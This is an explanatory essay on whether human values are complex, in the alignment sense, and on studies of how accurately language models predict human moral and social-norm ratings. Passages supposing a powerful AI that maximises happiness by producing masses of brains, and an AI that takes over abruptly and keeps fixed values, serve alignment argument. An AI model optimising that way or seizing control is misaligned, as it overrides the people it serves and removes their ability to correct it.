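# What language models' grasp of human moral judgment implies about the complexity of human values

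## What does it mean to call human values complex?

The complexity of value is the thesis that no short description captures what people care about. It comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial intelligence act as people intend. Its best-known statements are by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the subject since the 2000s. Many people in the field take the thesis for granted, as the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx noted in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), which argues against it.

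A large language model is an AI system that has learned, from a vast amount of text, to predict what comes next. Such models are good at judgment prediction, which means estimating how people will rate or classify an action, whether or not the predictor cares about the action. On some tests they come closer to average opinion than almost any individual respondent does. They learned value concepts (ideas such as cruelty, fairness or wrongness, which sort actions or outcomes as better or worse) largely by predicting text, without programmers giving them definitions. This success seems to conflict with the claim that a description of human values would have to be very long. Whether it refutes the claim depends on what "complex" means, and the word can refer to at least four different quantities.

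### How a language model rates an action

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build these systems. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is to guess the next piece. When the guess is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to improve similar guesses. After weeks or months, this produces a pretrained model, or base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a letter to an advice column, it will write more of the letter or the columnist's reply. To do that well, it needs some grasp of what columnists and their readers disapprove of.

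Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers may train it on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards and penalises outputs according to people's preferences. Some also train on written principles. A chatbot's moral opinions may come from the text it learned to predict, from post-training, or from both. Researchers have to test a base model to see what prediction alone supplied.

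Researchers usually get a moral or social rating from a model by asking for one. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers instead asked each model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. They repeated this five times for each scenario and averaged the answers.

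The people in the study gave their own views, while the models predicted the group's. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are already reporting a shared norm more than their personal taste. That is plausible for belching in a lift, but it would be much less plausible for abortion, where most people know that others disagree and answer for themselves anyway. The study also used commercial models that had undergone post-training, so their scores do not show how much pretraining contributed.

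### The thesis as Yudkowsky stated it

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) starts with a thought experiment. Your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot reach her. You own a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so whatever you specify will happen by some physically possible route. The Pump has no mind and does not accept English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. You hold up a photograph of your mother and set the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, rapidly moving it away from the centre.

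If you then rule out explosions, she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new rule still allows other bad outcomes, because you wanted her alive, unburned and not terrified, rather than just far away. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather avoid it. You would also have views about a convicted murderer dying to save her, and perhaps about losing every copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky concludes that the judgments a person would make have a finite but large description, and that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

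The story's point does not depend on whether a clever machine could work out what you meant. Yudkowsky stressed this in a preface he wrote in May 2024, during a dispute over what the thesis originally implied.

A later reference entry, Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (last edited in 2016), states the thesis for AI. For an AI to do the right things "without further looking at humans", its preferences would need to contain a large amount of data. The entry summarizes this by saying there is "no simple and non-meta solution". Yudkowsky therefore denies only that a short specification of good outcomes could work without further reference to human beings. An instruction such as "find out what people want and do that" is short, but it is a meta solution, since the detail still has to come from people.

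The entry's argument rests mainly on two considerations. The first is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and honour. Yudkowsky argues that shortening the list by treating some items as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness, works only for a weak agent with few options. A very powerful agent that cared about happiness but not freedom would skip freedom and produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

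The other consideration is a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Yudkowsky puts the share that would compress to 990 bytes at under 1 in 1,024, but the true share is much smaller, under 1 in 2^79, because compressing that far saves 80 bits. But the argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values were not. The orbits of the planets also looked like a long list of facts, and they turned out to follow short laws. The counting argument shows that a simple principle behind human values would need an explanation, but it doesn't rule out such a principle.

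De Font-Reaulx thinks there is a good deal of structure to find. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things the cousin surely does want, such as health. In his formula, the value V of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is whatever value the outcome has in itself, and each Impact term measures how much the outcome changes a person's prospects of some other thing xᵢ that he or she cares about. A person's attitudes to countless outcomes then follow from a set of basic values and a model of how the world works. This is a good reason not to measure the complexity of values by the number of separate judgments people would make. It leaves open how long the list of basic values is, and Frankena's list was meant to contain only those. The formula also makes plain that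 much of the work falls to the model of the world, and "complex" changes its meaning according to whether that model counts as part of the description.

### Four senses of "complex"

**Description length** is the sense Yudkowsky had in mind. Let v be some full record of human values, for instance which of any two outcomes people would prefer. Its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program p that produces v from scratch on a fixed general-purpose computer U:

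K(v) = min { |p| : U(p) = v }

Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant, but no program can calculate K for every string. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the usual proof by contradiction. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could use it to find and print "the first string with complexity above n". For large n, this second program would be much shorter than n bits, so the string's complexity would be below n. People can set an upper bound on K(v) by finding a program that works, but they have no general way to show that no shorter one exists.

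Taken literally, K also ignores running time. Yudkowsky allows that some machine with about 100 states might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. He excludes such programs because they are neither feasible nor acceptable. The thesis is therefore about descriptions that someone could use. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the quantity less precise than the formula suggests.

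**Conditional description length** is the number of bits still needed to pick out v for a system that already has a body of knowledge w:

K(v|w) = min { |p| : U(p, w) = v }

The two lengths fit together by a chain rule, which is exact up to a comparatively small (logarithmic) error:

K(v,w) ≈ K(w) + K(v|w)

The shortest way to write down both the knowledge and the values is to write down the knowledge and then whatever the values add to it. The length of that addition depends on what the knowledge already contains. For example, a novel of 600,000 characters takes about 1.2 million bits to write down, even if a good compressor gets English down to two bits per character. But a librarian whose shelves hold a million books, including that one, needs only the title, or a shelf number of just 20 bits, since 2^20 is just over a million. The novel is as complex as before, but 20 bits are enough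 to locate it because the library already contains the text.

The same holds for values. Any program that prints both v and w can be trivially modified to print only v, so K(v) is at most about K(w) + K(v|w). If K(v|w) is tiny and K(w) is enormous, K(v) may be anything from tiny to enormous. A commenter in the discussion *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* calls the conditional quantity "relative complexity" and argues that specifying human values would take far less information given a snapshot of the Internet than from nothing. Yudkowsky's thesis is compatible with that, because using a snapshot of the Internet involves looking at humans very extensively.

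The two quantities are easy to confuse. Researchers have found that a model may represent moral badness along a single direction, meaning a line in the space of its internal activity along which one concept varies. In the comments on Gunnar Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), one reader took such findings as evidence that values are low-dimensional. Another replied that a model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, and that nobody could convey what an elephant is by sending one number to an alien who had never heard of elephants. The numbers that fix the direction specify a concept only inside a network that already has it, so they bear on K(v|w).

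**Sample complexity** counts examples instead of bits: how many a given learner needs in order to learn something to a given accuracy. Zarncke estimates it for a machine that infers what people want by watching them act, using a formula from the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. If behaviour depends on k features of a situation, then the number m of demonstrations that suffices is

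m ≥ 2k · ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

Here ε is the tolerated error, δ is the tolerated chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the demonstrator plans. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps (γ = 0.99), the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and about 21 billion for 1,000. Zarncke infers that values with 1,000 dimensions would be hopeless to learn. The formula doesn't support this inference, because it gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and fewer may be enough. It also assumes that the learner can already recognise the k features. For human values, learning to recognise features such as "humiliating" or "a broken promise" may be most of the task.

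A toy case shows how much sample complexity depends on the learner. Suppose a rule applies to strings of 100 binary digits, and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of the digits in 50 chosen positions are ones. The rule is short, since naming the positions takes at most 100 bits. A learner that treats each example as an equation will recover it from little more than 100 random strings. A learner that looks for single digits correlated with the answer will fail even with a billion strings, because there are no such digits. Conversely, a learner may need very little data to identify something with a long description, as when the librarian works out which million-bit novel you mean from its title.

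**The complexity of value formation** is about the process, from genes through development and culture, by which a person comes to care about things. Write g for the machinery a child starts with and e for everything the child goes on to experience. If the two together determine the values, then

K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e) + a constant

and a small K(g) leaves plenty of room for a large K(v). One of Zarncke's commenters makes this point about the brain: simple reward signals can train complicated values into it, because the rest of the information arrives with experience. (How much the genome itself could hold is a separate matter.) The reverse can happen as well. A parliament may spend two years of hearings and amendments arriving at a speed limit of 30.

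### Fragility

People often mention complexity and fragility together, and an older wiki version of *Complexity of value* defines both. Fragility of value is the claim that optimising for a slightly wrong description of human values would lose most of what people value. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues for this by imagining minds that each lack one human value. A mind with nearly all human values but no boredom might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that didn't care whether its feelings were about something real might forever enjoy the sense of discovery without discovering anything. If the value of conscious experience were missing, there may be nobody there to enjoy anything. Yudkowsky claims that more than one value is essential in this way, but not that all are.

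The wiki's analogy is a telephone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. This illustrates fragility well, but it also shows how little fragility has to do with length, since a ten-digit number takes only about 33 bits. A photograph may take millions of bits, yet the face in it is still recognisable if you spoil one pixel in a hundred.

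Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), uses faces to question whether the deletions are realistic. Someone who writes down by hand what a face is might forget the nostrils. A system that learns faces from data makes different, usually smaller mistakes, and she expects learned values to have similarly mild flaws. She also points out that the argument assumes an AI that takes over the world abruptly and keeps its first set of values, with nobody able to correct it. Her doubts about fragility would stand even if K(v) were huge. They are less convincing for a system that searches very hard for outcomes that score highly on its learned values, because such a search can find cases unlike anything in the data, where a small error may matter a great deal.

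### Whose values, and in what condition

The "human values" that v has stood for so far could be at least two things: stated values, which are what people say when asked, or idealised values, which are what they would endorse after ideal reflection, however that is defined. A comment under *A case for AI alignment being difficult* adds the complication that children learn what they are supposed to say about values while also having some built-in sense of what to aim for, and that what they say is easier to fake than this sense.

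Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives examples of how a person's stated and idealised values can differ. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and he would stop caring in that way if he knew. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child. He also sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. A record of his stated values has to include all three opinions, but they conflict, so a record of his idealised values has to leave one out.

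A record of idealised values could be shorter or longer than a record of people's actual opinions. Jeremy Bentham, who tried to reduce all value to pleasure, could have accepted that people's opinions are messy and still held that the truth behind them can be stated in one line. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can finally establish the complexity thesis without first settling what makes something valuable, for instance whether it is what people would endorse once their principles and their judgments about cases agreed. Carlsmith doubts that reflection has a single end point. It is unclear, for example, whether ideal reflection includes reading a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Human goals are not stored separately from the rest of the mind, so there is nothing to hold fixed while people's knowledge grows, and different procedures for reflection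 may give different results. If they do, K(v) for idealised values has no definite size until someone chooses a procedure.

### What evidence from language models can reach

Tests of judgment prediction compare a model's answers with what people said, so they mainly concern stated values. They can't check a model's predictions of what people would think if reflection changed their minds. They also don't test whether values are fragile, because answering a questionnaire puts no optimising pressure on the answers. Testing fragility would require a system that acted on a model's estimates and optimised hard for them. The tests provide almost no evidence about how values form. A model that learns from text written by people who already cared about things shows that the text contains information about human values, but not how a child acquires that information or comes to care.

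A successful model puts an upper bound on sample complexity by showing that a certain amount of text is enough for one kind of learner. That bound is high, because the training data runs to trillions of words. The size of the file containing the model is an upper bound on description length, but a loose one, because most of the file has nothing to do with morality. Yudkowsky's thesis requires a lower bound, which no test result could supply.

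The evidence bears most directly on conditional description length. The prompt that Strimling and colleagues used runs to fewer than 200 words, or roughly 8,000 bits at eight bits per character, and given a trained model, it yields a fair estimate of American opinion about 555 scenarios. Writing out 555 whole-number ratings from 0 to 9 takes only about 1,850 bits, less than a quarter as many. The prompt is therefore a shorter description than a list of ratings only if the same wording also gives accurate ratings for thousands of situations that nobody has yet asked people about.

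## How accurately do language models predict human moral judgments?

In 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* that moral ratings from OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 closely matched average human ratings. The researchers had doubted it would do so well. They used 464 scenarios from five published papers, with acts as different as shouting at a waiter, taking another driver's parking space and pulling a person out of the path of a car. Each was rated from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), and the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the paired ratings lie exactly on a rising straight line.

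The researchers had given the model 16 other scenarios beforehand, and they checked whether it had memorised the rest. In one dataset, its ratings correlated above 0.93 with those of every age group and gender they compared. They suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on features that are obvious from a short description: whether someone acted on purpose, whether damage resulted and whether there was a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse when considerations conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers called the result "just one anecdote".

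Later models have done at least as well. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, collected ratings of 144 scenarios, half of them new rewordings, from 727 Americans who matched the national population in age, gender and ethnicity. The correlation with these ratings was 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for GPT-5.

### Predicting an average and giving a verdict

In their study of everyday norms, Strimling and colleagues compared models with individual people. They calculated how far each of the 555 participants' ratings were from the group's averages on the 0-to-9 scale, then did the same for each model.

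| Model | Average error (points) | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's answers rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any participant did. Its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in those ratings (R² = 0.89), compared with 91% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.

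Beating individuals is easier than it sounds, because the participants, unlike the models, were giving their own views. If personal ratings follow a bell curve around the average with standard deviation σ, a typical person misses the average by

σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

If ratings of a scenario have a standard deviation of 2, one person's rating typically differs from the American average by about 1.6 points. A standard deviation of 2 is realistic for this study, which had about 40 ratings per scenario and a median standard error of 0.32 (0.32 × √40 ≈ 2). A participant could therefore know the American average for every scenario and still miss it by 1.6 points by giving an honest opinion. Because each person's score covers 50 scenarios, few people would get far below 1.6 by luck.

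Comparing the models with a small panel of people is more informative. Averaging the ratings of n people reduces the typical error to about 1.6/√n. After allowing for noise in the study's own averages, GPT-4.5's error roughly matches that of a panel of six, and Claude Sonnet 4's that of a panel of four. That is still impressive for systems with no firsthand experience of social situations. But nobody in the study tried to predict the average, so the results don't show whether the models would beat people at the same task.

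The models also made some of the same mistakes. All four overestimated how appropriate Americans find kissing at the movies, which people rated 4.57 and the models between 6.11 and 7.53. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and novels contain a lot of romance in cinemas but little about the people it annoys. Three of the models rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because people thought of hymns and scripture while the models' answers fitted reading a novel during the sermon. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Noise in the human averages would produce some correlation because it affects every model's error in the same way, but by a rough calculation it accounts for only about 0.1.

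Strimling and colleagues think these shared errors may reflect a limit on what a system can learn from text without experience. Some of the largest errors don't fit that explanation, because at least one other model trained on text got the same case roughly right. Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class 5.74 points too low, while GPT-5 was off by only 0.19. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.70 points too low, and no other model was off by much more than a point.

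### What a correlation hides

For human ratings x and model ratings y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Correlation ignores differences in overall level or scale, because its formula subtracts each set of ratings' average and divides by its spread. Suppose people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2, and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model is off by 1.33 points on average. Strimling and colleagues found a milder case in real data, where GPT-5 had a higher R² than GPT-4.5 but also a larger average error.

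A rater can also reach a high correlation with only coarse distinctions. Suppose human averages are spread evenly over the scale, and a rater only sorts each scenario, correctly, into the bottom, middle or top third, using three equally spaced scores. The correlation with the human averages is then √8/3, or 0.94, and R² is 8/9, or 0.89, the same as GPT-4.5's. On the 0-to-9 scale, such a rater answering 1.5, 4.5 or 7.5 would be off by 0.75 points on average, which is also close to the models' errors. The models don't work like this (GPT-4.5 gives finely graded answers and makes a few huge mistakes), but a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a fairly coarse grasp of what people think.

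A study led by the communication researcher Matthew Grizzard compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions more favourably than people did, and bad ones more harshly. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

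The comparison of 9 with 57 exaggerates the problem somewhat. Averaging hundreds of people's scores nearly always gives an unusual decimal, so the human averages would differ even for situations that people regard as equally bad. The more serious problem is that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

Dillion and colleagues responded to Grizzard's criticism in their 2026 study. They split their human sample into random halves 1,000 times. The two halves' averages differed by a mean of 0.23 points, and the difference was statistically significant every time. Such a difference is therefore not enough to show that a prediction is bad. However, the models' errors were clearly larger than the gap between the halves. GPT-5's mean squared error was 1.00, which corresponds to a typical miss of about one point on a scale from −4 to 4. Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller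 model, had a lower error of 0.57, and GPT-3.5 had a higher one of 1.92. The study found no consistent tendency for GPT-5 or Qwen to rate acts too high or too low overall.

The right metric depends on what the ratings are for. Someone who wants to replace a survey with a model needs the ratings themselves to be accurate, and Grizzard's results are a good reason not to use GPT-4o this way. Uniformly exaggerated ratings matter less when the question is whether a model has learned a value concept, because they can be corrected by multiplying by one number and adding another. But this kind of correction can't separate two situations that received the same score.

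### Whose judgments do the models predict?

Most of the studies so far concern Americans. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models against two international surveys. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they found 19 kinds of behaviour, and a Pew Research Center survey covered eight moral topics in 39 countries. The models were told to recall a country's norms, reason step by step and then give a score. The best model on the World Values Survey, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90. Averaged over the models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others.

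These results depend heavily on how researchers question the model. In *EvalMORAAL*, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with the World Values Survey. In the earlier *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), which asked for a number straight away, its correlation was only 0.50. Many older or smaller models in that study had correlations near zero or below, including pretrained models such as Bloom. But Bloom dates from 2022, so its failure is weak evidence about what a current model learns from pretraining alone.

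Correlations of this kind also mix knowledge of which acts people generally condemn more with knowledge of how countries differ. In most countries, people condemn stealing more than divorce, so a model that gave the same answers for every country could still do quite well when all countries and topics are combined. To test knowledge of cultural differences, researchers have to take one topic at a time and check whether the model correctly identifies which societies are stricter about it.

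Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against survey data. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The researchers asked each model to estimate every society's average rating for every scenario. For each scenario, they then correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. The mean correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, and correcting for noise raised this range only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

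The models also made societies look too similar. Their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. Understating differences can be reasonable for a forecaster with little information. A forecaster whose guesses about which societies are stricter correlate with the truth at 0.3 minimises squared error by making the estimated differences 0.3 times as large as the real ones. The models' more basic failure was in telling which societies were stricter, and they did this so poorly that their estimates should have varied even less to minimise squared error.

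The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Prompting in local languages helped a little, but not reliably. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced the difference when prompted in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were usually closest to their own estimates for the United States.

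The survey is an imperfect benchmark because about 70% of respondents were students and the samples were not nationally representative. But on three questions about values, differences between its samples correlated fairly well (0.73 to 0.85) with those in representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

Models seem to have similar trouble with broader moral concerns. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared model estimates for 48 countries with the answers of 90,802 people and found that the models stereotyped non-Western populations, especially in the Middle East. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the questionnaire covered care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and the models included GPT-4o and versions of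 Llama and Gemini. Dolan also reports that the models overestimated how strongly people in countries such as the United States and Canada endorse moral concerns, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Some of the gap could come from the surveys, because people in different countries may use rating scales differently, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out about the World Values Survey. But this could not easily explain Eriksson's low correlations for individual scenarios, because a society that generally gives high ratings would give them to talking as well as kissing.

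### Disagreement within a country

An average can describe a view that nobody holds. If half the population rates an act −4 and the other half rates it 4, the average is 0, which on this scale means morally neutral. A model can predict that average perfectly, but its prediction won't show that people disagree.

Researchers have often tested whether models capture disagreement by asking a model the same question many times and treating the answers as a simulated population. This works badly because a model tends to repeat nearly the same answer. Dillion and colleagues (2026) instead asked models what share of people would choose each rating, or how widely the ratings would spread, and the results generally matched human responses much better. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the standard deviation of people's actual ratings, so it could predict to some extent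 which scenarios divide people.

Predicting individuals was harder still. Dillion and colleagues gave the model Llama 3.3 the age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area of 16,000 people who had answered an international survey on family values. Its predictions correlated with their answers at only 0.28. The low correlation reflects the limits of both the profiles and the model, since people with identical profiles often disagree. Dillion and colleagues don't report how well the best possible predictor could do with the same information.

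Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared language models with nearly 700 annotators who had marked moral themes such as care, fairness or loyalty in more than 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. To handle disagreement among the annotators, they used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each annotator was and how likely each text was to contain each theme, rather than treating the majority vote as the truth. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. On average, the models missed 19% of the moral themes, compared with 53% for people, but raised more false alarms (16% against 10%).

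Noticing that a text expresses concern about loyalty is a different task from judging whether an act is disloyal. The method also assumes that each text has a correct label that annotators either find or miss. If people really differ about what counts as a moral theme, the method counts some of their opinions as mistakes. This matters in practice because the human miss rate is over half, so the estimated truth often includes themes that a typical annotator did not mark.

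### Average verdicts and stated values

There is strong evidence that language models predict average American opinion well for short, clearly described acts. Several models from different companies rank the morality of such acts much as the public does, and on everyday norms their estimates are about as accurate as the average of a small panel. This counts against the once common view that human morality is especially hard for language models to capture. It also shows that a trained model contains a good deal of information about one population's stated values, regardless of how much came from pretraining or post-training.

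But average ratings of individual acts contain much less information than a full record of which of any two outcomes people would prefer. Suppose Americans rate a certain lie −2 and a certain theft −3. Those ratings don't show whether they would approve of telling the lie to prevent the theft, or whether their answer would change if the victim of the theft were rich and the person deceived were a friend. GPT-3.5's mistakes about disloyal coaches and killing in war involved conflicts of this kind. If most scenarios in a test describe one plainly good or bad act, a model has few chances to make such mistakes, so high accuracy on the test is weak evidence that the model can predict how people weigh one value against another.

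## Do the predictions hold for cases the models have not seen?

A model can match human ratings without having learned a value concept. Its training text may have contained the test scenarios, or sentences much like them, along with people's judgments of them, so it only has to repeat those judgments. A model that has learned what cruelty is can also rate acts that nobody has described before. The two kinds of model would score equally well on familiar scenarios but differ on new ones, especially when a new sentence is worded almost like an old one but means something different.

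Most published tests can't distinguish recall from understanding. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases. Once such a set is public, later models may have trained on it.

### Rewordings that change the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 of the 464 scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had closely matched people. They changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, so that the sentence looked similar but meant something different. They then randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the rewordings from −4 to 4.

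GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and Centaur rated both versions. Centaur is the same Llama model, trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The instructions warned both people and models that some words might be surprising but were not errors.

| Original / reworded act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
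| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner / key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher with the human averages. On the reworded ones, the correlation was 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. People's average ratings differed by 2.20 points between the two versions of a scenario, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur.

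GPT-4o-mini could have reached a correlation of 0.53 while ignoring the changes completely, so the figure does not establish partial understanding. All 30 original acts were clearly good or clearly bad. Suppose a rater correctly labels each original "good" or "bad", with no finer distinctions, and gives the reworded version the same label. Calculated from the published averages, this rater's correlation with people would be 0.99 on the originals and 0.52 on the rewordings, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 0.99 and 0.53. People's average rating crossed neutral in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

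A more direct measure compares the changes themselves. If Δh is the change in people's average rating between the two versions of a scenario, and Δm is the change in the model's, then

b = Σ(Δh · Δm) / Σ(Δh)²

is about 1 for a model that moves as people do and 0 for one that ignores the rewordings. For GPT-4o-mini, b is about 0.12. Most of that comes from a few pairs, such as the traps.

Schröder and colleagues expect such failures. A machine learning system can be relied on for inputs that resemble its training data, and for a language model, they argue, this means similar strings of words rather than similar meanings. They also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as humans do to every possible input. But the proof shows only that failures must exist, not that they are common. People also fail to predict each other perfectly,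 and nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept of cruelty. The argument about strings of words is more useful because researchers can test it. If it is right, models should do badly whenever a rewording changes the meaning but keeps most of the words.

### Clearer rewordings and a newer model

Dillion and colleagues (2026) objected that many of these rewordings barely made sense. In one, a person rescued a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closed the elevator door on an elderly mosquito. It is unclear what a good moral judge should say about such cases.

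The human ratings give this objection some support. People rated helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" 1.76 on average, clearly on the good side. The original sentence used "cross" instead of "into", and many raters probably read the new version as if it still did. If so, a model that read the new version correctly would have been marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

Dillion and colleagues reworded 72 published scenarios, changing how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the affected person was, or whether the act was intentional. The new versions were unlikely to be in any model's training data. The sample of 727 Americans described earlier rated all the scenarios for morality and for how confusing they were.

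| Model | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Typical error, original (points) | Typical error, reworded (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The typical errors are square roots of the study's mean squared errors. Averaged over the models, the absolute error was 0.08 points higher for the rewordings, which was not statistically significant. The correlation dropped most for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, so that model may have depended more on familiar wording than the others did.

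Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. Its judgments had a correlation with people's of 0.53 on Schröder's rewordings and 0.94 on Dillion's. So most of the difference between the two studies must come from the scenarios or the procedure rather than from improvements in newer models.

Confusing wording explains part of it. People found Schröder's rewordings more confusing than Dillion's (average rating 2.70 against 1.58) and disagreed more about them. Dillion and colleagues ran their own four models on Schröder's scenarios and found absolute error 1.08 points higher for the rewordings than for the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63, which was still statistically significant. Adjusting for both confusion and disagreement among the raters reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer significant. On these estimates, confusion accounts for about two fifths of the gap, and the two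 factors together for about three fifths.

With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so there may be no gap left, or one as large as the original. Adjusting for disagreement may also hide real failures. People disagree more about difficult cases, and Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that models may do worse on these cases because they are difficult. Noise in the human averages can't explain the worst errors either. GPT-4o-mini missed the average rating for the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners by more than 5 points, and that sentence is unusual but not hard to understand. About 187 people rated it, with a standard deviation of 2.93, so the average is uncertain by only about 0.2 points (2.93/√187).

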